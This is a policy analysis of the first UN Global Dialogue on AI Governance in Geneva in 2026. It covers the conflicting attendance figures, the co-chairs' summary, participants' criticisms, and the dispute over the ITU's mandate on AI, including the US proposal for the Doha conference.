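China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, spoke in the discussion on bridging AI divides, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, a separate forum that China had proposed the year before. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that no Western countries and few African ones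 had joined.

The United States stayed away from the launch in September 2025 but sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, to the Dialogue. She spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. Taking part was a modest change. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes Strickland's superior, Kratsios, as saying in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI". Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that by June a State Department official saw some value in coordinating on "real-world harms", while still opposing global standards. Sending an adviser fits that narrower position, because Washington could join a discussion without accepting that the UN should make rules.

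Access to AI came up more consistently than any other theme, and Ayalew and his co-writers thought it the most likely to produce commitments. Indonesia's minister called for "capacity before compliance", meaning that countries need skills, computing power and money before others expect them to follow detailed rules. The Maldives asked for long-term investment in institutions and people, not only in applications. At a side event on Latin America and the Caribbean, delegates from the Cayman Islands described AI companies arriving on the islands while residents lacked the training for the jobs, according to notes by the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026).

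Agreement on access is easier than agreement on rights, partly because nobody has yet had to pay for access. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its statement *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The fund has no announced size, so it provides neither.

### Conflicting attendance figures

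The co-chairs' summary gives the lowest of the main attendance totals for the Dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports the summary's figures as more than 3,000 participants, 163 country delegations, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 other organisations. EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, the EU's account of the week, gives over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, academics, investors and rights groups, gives a lower number than the co-chairs' summary, and ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) gives the largest.

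| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2,200 people, over 100 countries | Global Network Initiative | The Dialogue, in an account of a talk with the co-chairs just after it |
| Over 3,000 people, 163 country delegations | CADE | The Dialogue, from the co-chairs' summary |
| Over 4,200 people, nearly 170 states | EJIL: Talk! | The Dialogue, with a link to the UN's website |
| Over 12,000 people, 177 countries | ITU | The AI for Good summit and the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) Forum, over the whole week |

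The figures above 4,000 probably include people who registered but did not come. Tammsaar was already using "more than 4,000" on the first day, before a final count was possible. The 163 delegations are the safest measure of how many governments took part, since the co-chairs published that number two months later and the UN still uses it. About thirty member states were therefore absent, although Guterres spoke of "193 nations" stepping through the door together.

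### The co-chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page reproduces the four areas where they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity rather than access alone.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
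- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring them together.

The word "safety" does not appear in any of the four areas, though most groups other than governments had ranked it first. The areas also leave out Guterres's common baselines for frontier systems, any duty for the companies that build those systems, and the environmental impact of data centres. Civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to endorse a precautionary approach and to list uses of AI that governments should ban, such as mass biometric surveillance, but the four areas include neither. The co-chairs were looking for points that nearly every government could accept, so their choices are understandable, but they leave most of the hard questions open.

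The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, as quoted in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

The summary has no legal force. The participants did not adopt a common text, although Xinhua's report that the conference "has called for" an inclusive governance system suggests that they did. The summary's influence depends on whether governments use it in the 2027 negotiations.

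### What meeting beside the summit changed

Holding the Dialogue alongside AI for Good let officials attend several meetings in one trip. This probably helped turnout, especially from ministries with small travel budgets, but no earlier standalone session exists for comparison. The ITU's total for the week rose only from over 11,000 in 2025 to over 12,000 in 2026, so the Dialogue did not bring in a large additional crowd, unless the ITU left Dialogue participants out of the count.

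The events overlapped more than the phrase "back-to-back" suggests. According to IISD, a sustainable development research institute, the WSIS Forum began on 6 July and the summit on 7 July, so all three events were under way on the Dialogue's second day. Large delegations could split up to cover them, but an official who came alone had to choose between them, and could attend only one of the two thematic discussions on the first afternoon.

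Business was present at both events, but the summit offered executives a more prominent role. In AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), industry groups asked for policies to expand access to computing power and data and close skills gaps. At the summit, a new ITU commission of company heads and political leaders met for the first time on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed. The summit also included technical work that the Dialogue could not do in two days, such as a workshop on AI testing and a new ITU group on the identity and behaviour of AI agents. Guterres said the summit would "complete" the Dialogue, but the ITU set up this work under its own programme and was not obliged to follow the co-chairs' conclusions.

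### What participants criticised

In January, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) advised against letting the session become two days of scripted national statements. The co-chairs partly avoided this. The thematic discussions and the Dialogue of Dialogues took up several hours, though some speakers in the thematic discussions had signed up in advance.

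In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions called the Dialogue an important start and praised the co-chairs, but found too few chances to engage directly with governments, too little representation of women and Indigenous Peoples, and uneven attention to human rights. Their requests included help with visas, clear confirmation for speakers and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels.

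Participants at a separate event just after the session were more worried about what happened to their contributions. According to the Global Network Initiative's report of the event, they concluded that UN processes provide places to talk but do not make clear how outsiders' input shapes the results. The complaint is fair, given that the process received over 1,500 submissions and produced an 18-page summary. The co-chairs did publish the submissions and an analysis of them, so others can at least check what they left out.

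Tanner and colleagues summarise a somewhat more favourable discussion. Several experts considered the session a partial success, and more than one saw it as the first real opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the debate abstract. They also noted that the Panel has a three-year term, while only one more meeting of the Dialogue is certain so far.

### Preparing for New York

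The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026, Baerbock's successor as President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as co-chairs, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. Their job is harder than López and Tammsaar's because they must also lead the consultations on common understandings.

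The Panel has begun publishing briefs on particular themes, and its next annual report will also inform the session. The civil society coalitions want the new co-chairs to attend the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting on internet policy, and consult people outside government there.

Child protection looks like the most promising subject for an early agreement. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) singles it out among the themes in the co-chairs' summary, and the EU, Indonesia and Iraq all raised it in Geneva. Tammsaar thought governments might put aside their political differences on this issue. They could easily agree on a text that only deplores harm to children, but it would be harder to agree to ask companies to show that a system is safe before children can use it, as Guterres proposed.

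## The dispute over the ITU's role in AI governance

The ITU helped coordinate the Dialogue's secretariat and holds governance talks at its summit, but governments have never clearly told it to work on AI governance. Their main instruction on AI is Resolution 214, which the Plenipotentiary Conference adopted in Bucharest in 2022. Before the conference met again in Doha in November 2026, the United States proposed to forbid the ITU from working on AI governance.

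### What governments told the ITU to do

The ITU's *Resolution 214* (2022) gives the agency two main jobs. The first is to help countries build the networks that AI depends on, such as a fast connection for a clinic that uses diagnostic software. The second is to apply AI to the networks themselves, for instance to predict congestion.

In another, broader clause, governments told the Secretary-General to keep working with other UN agencies on uses of AI for sustainable development, "such as through the AI for Good platform". These uses could include a tool that spots crop disease, even if it did nothing for telecommunications. Governments also asked the ITU to share advice, particularly with developing countries, but only about AI that supports telecommunications.

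The words "governance", "ethics", "regulation" and "safety" do not appear in the resolution. It mentions standards only in a passage about other organisations, including UNESCO, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and a joint committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. It covers the ITU's own standards work indirectly, by instructing the directors of the ITU's three bureaux to keep supporting their branches' work on AI for telecommunications.

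This text drew on two drafts. European governments submitted one in August 2022 through CEPT, their association of postal and telecoms authorities. The title of CEPT's *Draft New Resolution [EUR-2]* (2022) mentioned both telecommunications and the UN's wider development agenda. The instruction to focus on networks comes almost word for word from the other draft, Canada and the United States' *Draft New Resolution [CAN/USA-1]* (2022). That draft also had a separate paragraph limiting the ITU's AI work to its competence in telecommunications. The final version keeps the phrase "within its mandate and core competencies" but drops the words that tied it to telecommunications.

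That was a small loosening, and the focus stayed narrow. So the United States already wanted to keep the ITU's work close to its networks before the Trump administration. American businesses have had similar worries about the ITU's role in the internet. After the Bucharest conference, USCIB, a US business association, reported with approval that American negotiators had managed to "hold the line" against more ambitious changes to a separate resolution on internet networks.

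### How well the work fits

Much of the ITU's AI work fits easily within Resolution 214. The agency's 2025 report to the Council describes studies on using AI to monitor the radio spectrum, predict how radio waves travel and manage networks. Another ITU report adds work on call signalling and on dividing one mobile network into several virtual ones. No other body has a better claim to this work, which probably accounts for a good part of the ITU's more than 315 AI standards.

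Other projects depend on the AI for Good clause. The ITU leads a group that tests AI in early warning systems for disasters. One pilot maps people that digital networks do not reach and has first results for eight countries, including Vanuatu, Haiti and Somalia. The AI training courses and the health initiative also fall under the clause, since they use AI for development or help people use it.

The governance work is harder to fit within the ITU's mandate. Besides the governance days, the 2025 report covers a survey of member states' AI policies and regulations, a course on AI governance, and a joint statement on protecting children that the ITU was drafting with the UN's Committee on the Rights of the Child. The ITU could argue that countries need sensible rules before they can benefit from AI, which would bring this work under the AI for Good clause. It could also cite the term "telecommunications/information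 and communication technologies", which is broad enough to cover almost any computer system.

The second argument is hard to accept because if AI were simply one of the technologies already in the ITU's remit, governments would have had little reason to write a resolution about how AI and those technologies support each other. The first argument is more plausible, but it relies on a very broad reading of a clause about "use cases".

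The ITU also described its programme as "amplified" by two General Assembly resolutions on AI. These give political support but do not widen the ITU's mandate, because it is independent of the Assembly. The ITU's own standards assembly adopted *Resolution 101* in New Delhi in 2024. The secretariat cited it as recognition of the agency's role in "trusted AI standards", although its title limits the subject to AI "in support of" telecommunications.

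The best defence of the governance work is that member states knew about it. The secretariat reported on its AI activities every year, and according to the ITU's account of the 2025 Council meeting, the Council noted the report. Noting a report does not mean approving everything in it, but governments that considered the governance days unlawful had regular chances to object.

The secretariat also asked them for extra AI funding in 2025 and again in 2026. Between the two requests, Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin ordered a review of the agency's AI work. According to the ITU, staff listed more than 100 activities, checked them against ITU and UN resolutions, and assessed whether to expand, maintain or end each one. The March 2026 report then grouped the work under three headings, one of which the ITU called "Standards and Policy". The ITU was therefore officially describing policy as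 part of its AI programme almost seven months before it posted the American proposal on Resolution 214.

### Six proposals for Doha

The United States had been preparing to narrow the agency's work for some time. Its *Proposed updates to the ITU Strategic Plan (Resolution 71 Annex 1)* (2025), submitted on 31 December, called for the 2028 to 2031 plan to concentrate on the "core mission" and included the aim of "preventing expansion of the core mission". In March 2026, the United States asked governments to leave the ITU's Constitution and Convention unchanged because, according to its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), revising resolutions was a more effective way to change the agency's direction.

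The proposal on Resolution 214 was one of fourteen addenda to that submission. The ITU posted the proposal on 25 October, about two weeks before the conference opened. According to *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a CircleID article by the telecoms consultant Anthony Rutkowski, it would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics.

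The Trump administration officially calls all AI "super intelligence", but most people who work on AI use the word for a system far more capable than any human. The American wording would have made a resolution about managing mobile networks seem to be about machines that do not yet exist. It would also have required other governments to adopt one country's term in a text that applies to all of them.

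The ban mattered more than the name because it could have ended the governance days, the course and the survey. It might also have prevented the ITU from doing its share of the Dialogue's secretariat work, since helping to organise a UN meeting on AI governance would probably count as supporting AI governance. In that case, the Dialogue would have lost some of its staff support, although the United States had let the General Assembly create it without calling for a vote.

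Such a ban would have been difficult to apply to standards. The ITU is working with ISO and IEC on watermarks that identify media as AI-made. Engineers would call a watermarking standard a technical specification, but a government that requires labels on AI-made images needs such a standard to enforce its law. The American proposal might have stopped the ITU from writing it or changed little, depending on how strictly the proposal was read.

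The other five proposals came from the African Telecommunications Union, CEPT, Australia, the Arab states, and China, India and Viet Nam jointly. None sought anything comparable to the American ban. Rutkowski calls all five "modest", which is partly praise, since he treats the 2022 text as a global consensus worth keeping. The joint proposal is notable because China and India are rivals and seldom need each other's help to propose an amendment.

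### What Doha adopted

The conference ended on 27 November. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the ITU's 194 member states took part and 158 signed the Final Acts, the collected legal texts. The ITU posted a provisional version the same day but restricted it to authorised users, so neither the adopted wording on AI nor what happened to the American ban is public.

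Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, reports that delegates at the conference agreed on priorities that included promoting the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", supporting international AI standards and best practices "for more efficient, resilient" communication technologies, and helping developing countries build skills.

The list is close to Resolution 214 of 2022. Standards are still meant to improve networks, and help for developing countries is still about skills. The list now mentions standards explicitly, which the ITU's instructions four years earlier did not. It uses the ordinary term "AI", so the American name was probably not adopted, although a press announcement need not follow a resolution's wording.

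The AI priority does not mention governance, regulation or ethics. This could mean that governments accepted some of the American limits, or only that they left the ITU's role in governance unaddressed, as before. The second seems more likely, because the conference chair described the decisions as a consensus, and governments that had just attended the Dialogue in large numbers had little reason to forbid the ITU from helping with it. But the announcement would also be consistent with a compromise clause telling the ITU to leave governance to other bodies.

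Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes the result as an agreement to expand the ITU's work on AI. It is fair to read the priorities as meaning more work, but not a wider mandate, at least until the text is available.

### The summit as a neutral host

Governments disagree about the ITU's mandate, while most complaints about its summit come from outside government. The ITU has presented AI for Good as a neutral platform since 2017, but in July 2025 one of the summit's keynote speakers publicly disputed its neutrality.

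Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, studies the harms that AI systems and their training data can cause. In an account published after the talk, Birhane wrote that the organisers had asked for changes about two hours before it began and had gone through the slides for over an hour. According to this account, Birhane had to remove mentions of Palestine and Israel, change "genocide" to "war crimes", and cut a slide on Meta's alleged use of pirated data. Birhane described the choice as making the cuts or cancelling the talk, and gave the shortened version.

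This is one participant's account of a private conversation, but it is specific about what changed. UN agencies are usually cautious about accusations against member states, so an official might have removed the references to Israel from any speech. That caution does not explain the removal of the slide about Meta, because a company has no diplomatic standing. The organisers of an event about the benefits of AI should let a researcher criticise a named developer, particularly if they invited that researcher to give a keynote.

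The summit's dependence on industry sponsors makes the problem worse, because organisers may worry about offending a sponsor even if it demands nothing. The usual remedy is government funding. The secretariat's requests for more AI funding can be read as an attempt to secure this, though nothing suggests the money would replace sponsorship rather than add to it.

In July 2026 the ITU gave business leaders a larger role when it set up the AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Kagame's appointment gives an African government a leading place, which few AI forums have done. Benioff's company sells AI products and gains when more organisations adopt them. That makes it awkward for him to advise on when to hold back, though it does not disqualify him from advising on how to spread AI.

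### Arguments over a larger role

The case for the ITU begins with its membership. Mukherjee reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, the agency's deputy head, has also discussed its role in governing AI by referring to its origins in standardising the telegraph. The comparison is only partly useful, because AI companies are under less pressure to accept a common standard. Telegraph messages could not cross a border without common rules, whereas a company can sell an AI model abroad without any agreement on safety.

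Francis (2024), the vice chair of the consultancy Access Partnership, accepted that companies would need persuading and that competitors find it hard to coordinate. He argued that the big AI developers should support the UN's power to convene and help it decide faster. In return, they would get fairer and quicker deployment, with internationally recognised safety norms. Rutkowski replied under the article in a comment headed "Misplaced Concern", which began by pointing out that the ITU is an independent treaty organisation. This matters because support for the UN in general does not settle which of its agencies should do the work, or whether that agency's members have agreed to it.

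Some people want the ITU to go much further. In *Call for AI red lines*, Hill (2025) asked an ITU expert group to consider binding treaty provisions on the use of AI in international telecommunications services. The group was reviewing the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on cross-border services. Hill's idea stays within the ITU's field and would give the agency something stronger than voluntary standards. But governments could not even agree on whether to keep reviewing the treaty. Some proposals for Doha would have reopened negotiations, and others would have ended the review.

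The dispute over the treaty is part of an older dispute about the internet. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* identifies the central issue as how far the ITU's responsibilities should extend. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports an open internet, opposed extending the ITU's role to internet architecture and identifiers, which technical bodies open to companies and engineers already handle. Its objection was not about AI, but critics can make the same objection to an ITU role in AI governance, since only states vote on the ITU's direction.

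The ITU's defenders can point to its company and university members and to its open health group. This is a good defence of its work on standards but a weaker one of its work on policy, where the people most likely to challenge governments and companies have no vote and may have little control over the slides they present, as Birhane found.

A more practical worry is that the ITU duplicates other bodies' work. Rutkowski notes that in 2022 the AI community was looking mainly to the OECD for common guidance. Canada and the United States listed existing work by the OECD, UNESCO and the G20 in their draft that year. The ITU replies that it coordinates with other bodies. It co-chairs the UN's working group on AI with UNESCO, and one of its study groups maintains a list of AI standards from many organisations, including standards still in development. The list helps engineers avoid duplicating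 standards, but it does less to stop several agencies from holding similar conferences on AI policy.

The OECD, however, cannot easily replace the ITU for poorer countries. It has 38 members, most of them rich, while nearly every government belongs to the ITU and can vote on its work. A ministry in Vanuatu that wants to know which of its islands lack a connection already has a reason to deal with the ITU, and could get AI training through the same officials. This argument supports giving the ITU a role in practical help much more than it supports letting the ITU decide how governments should regulate the developers of advanced models, where it has no clear mandate and no power to enforce its decisions.
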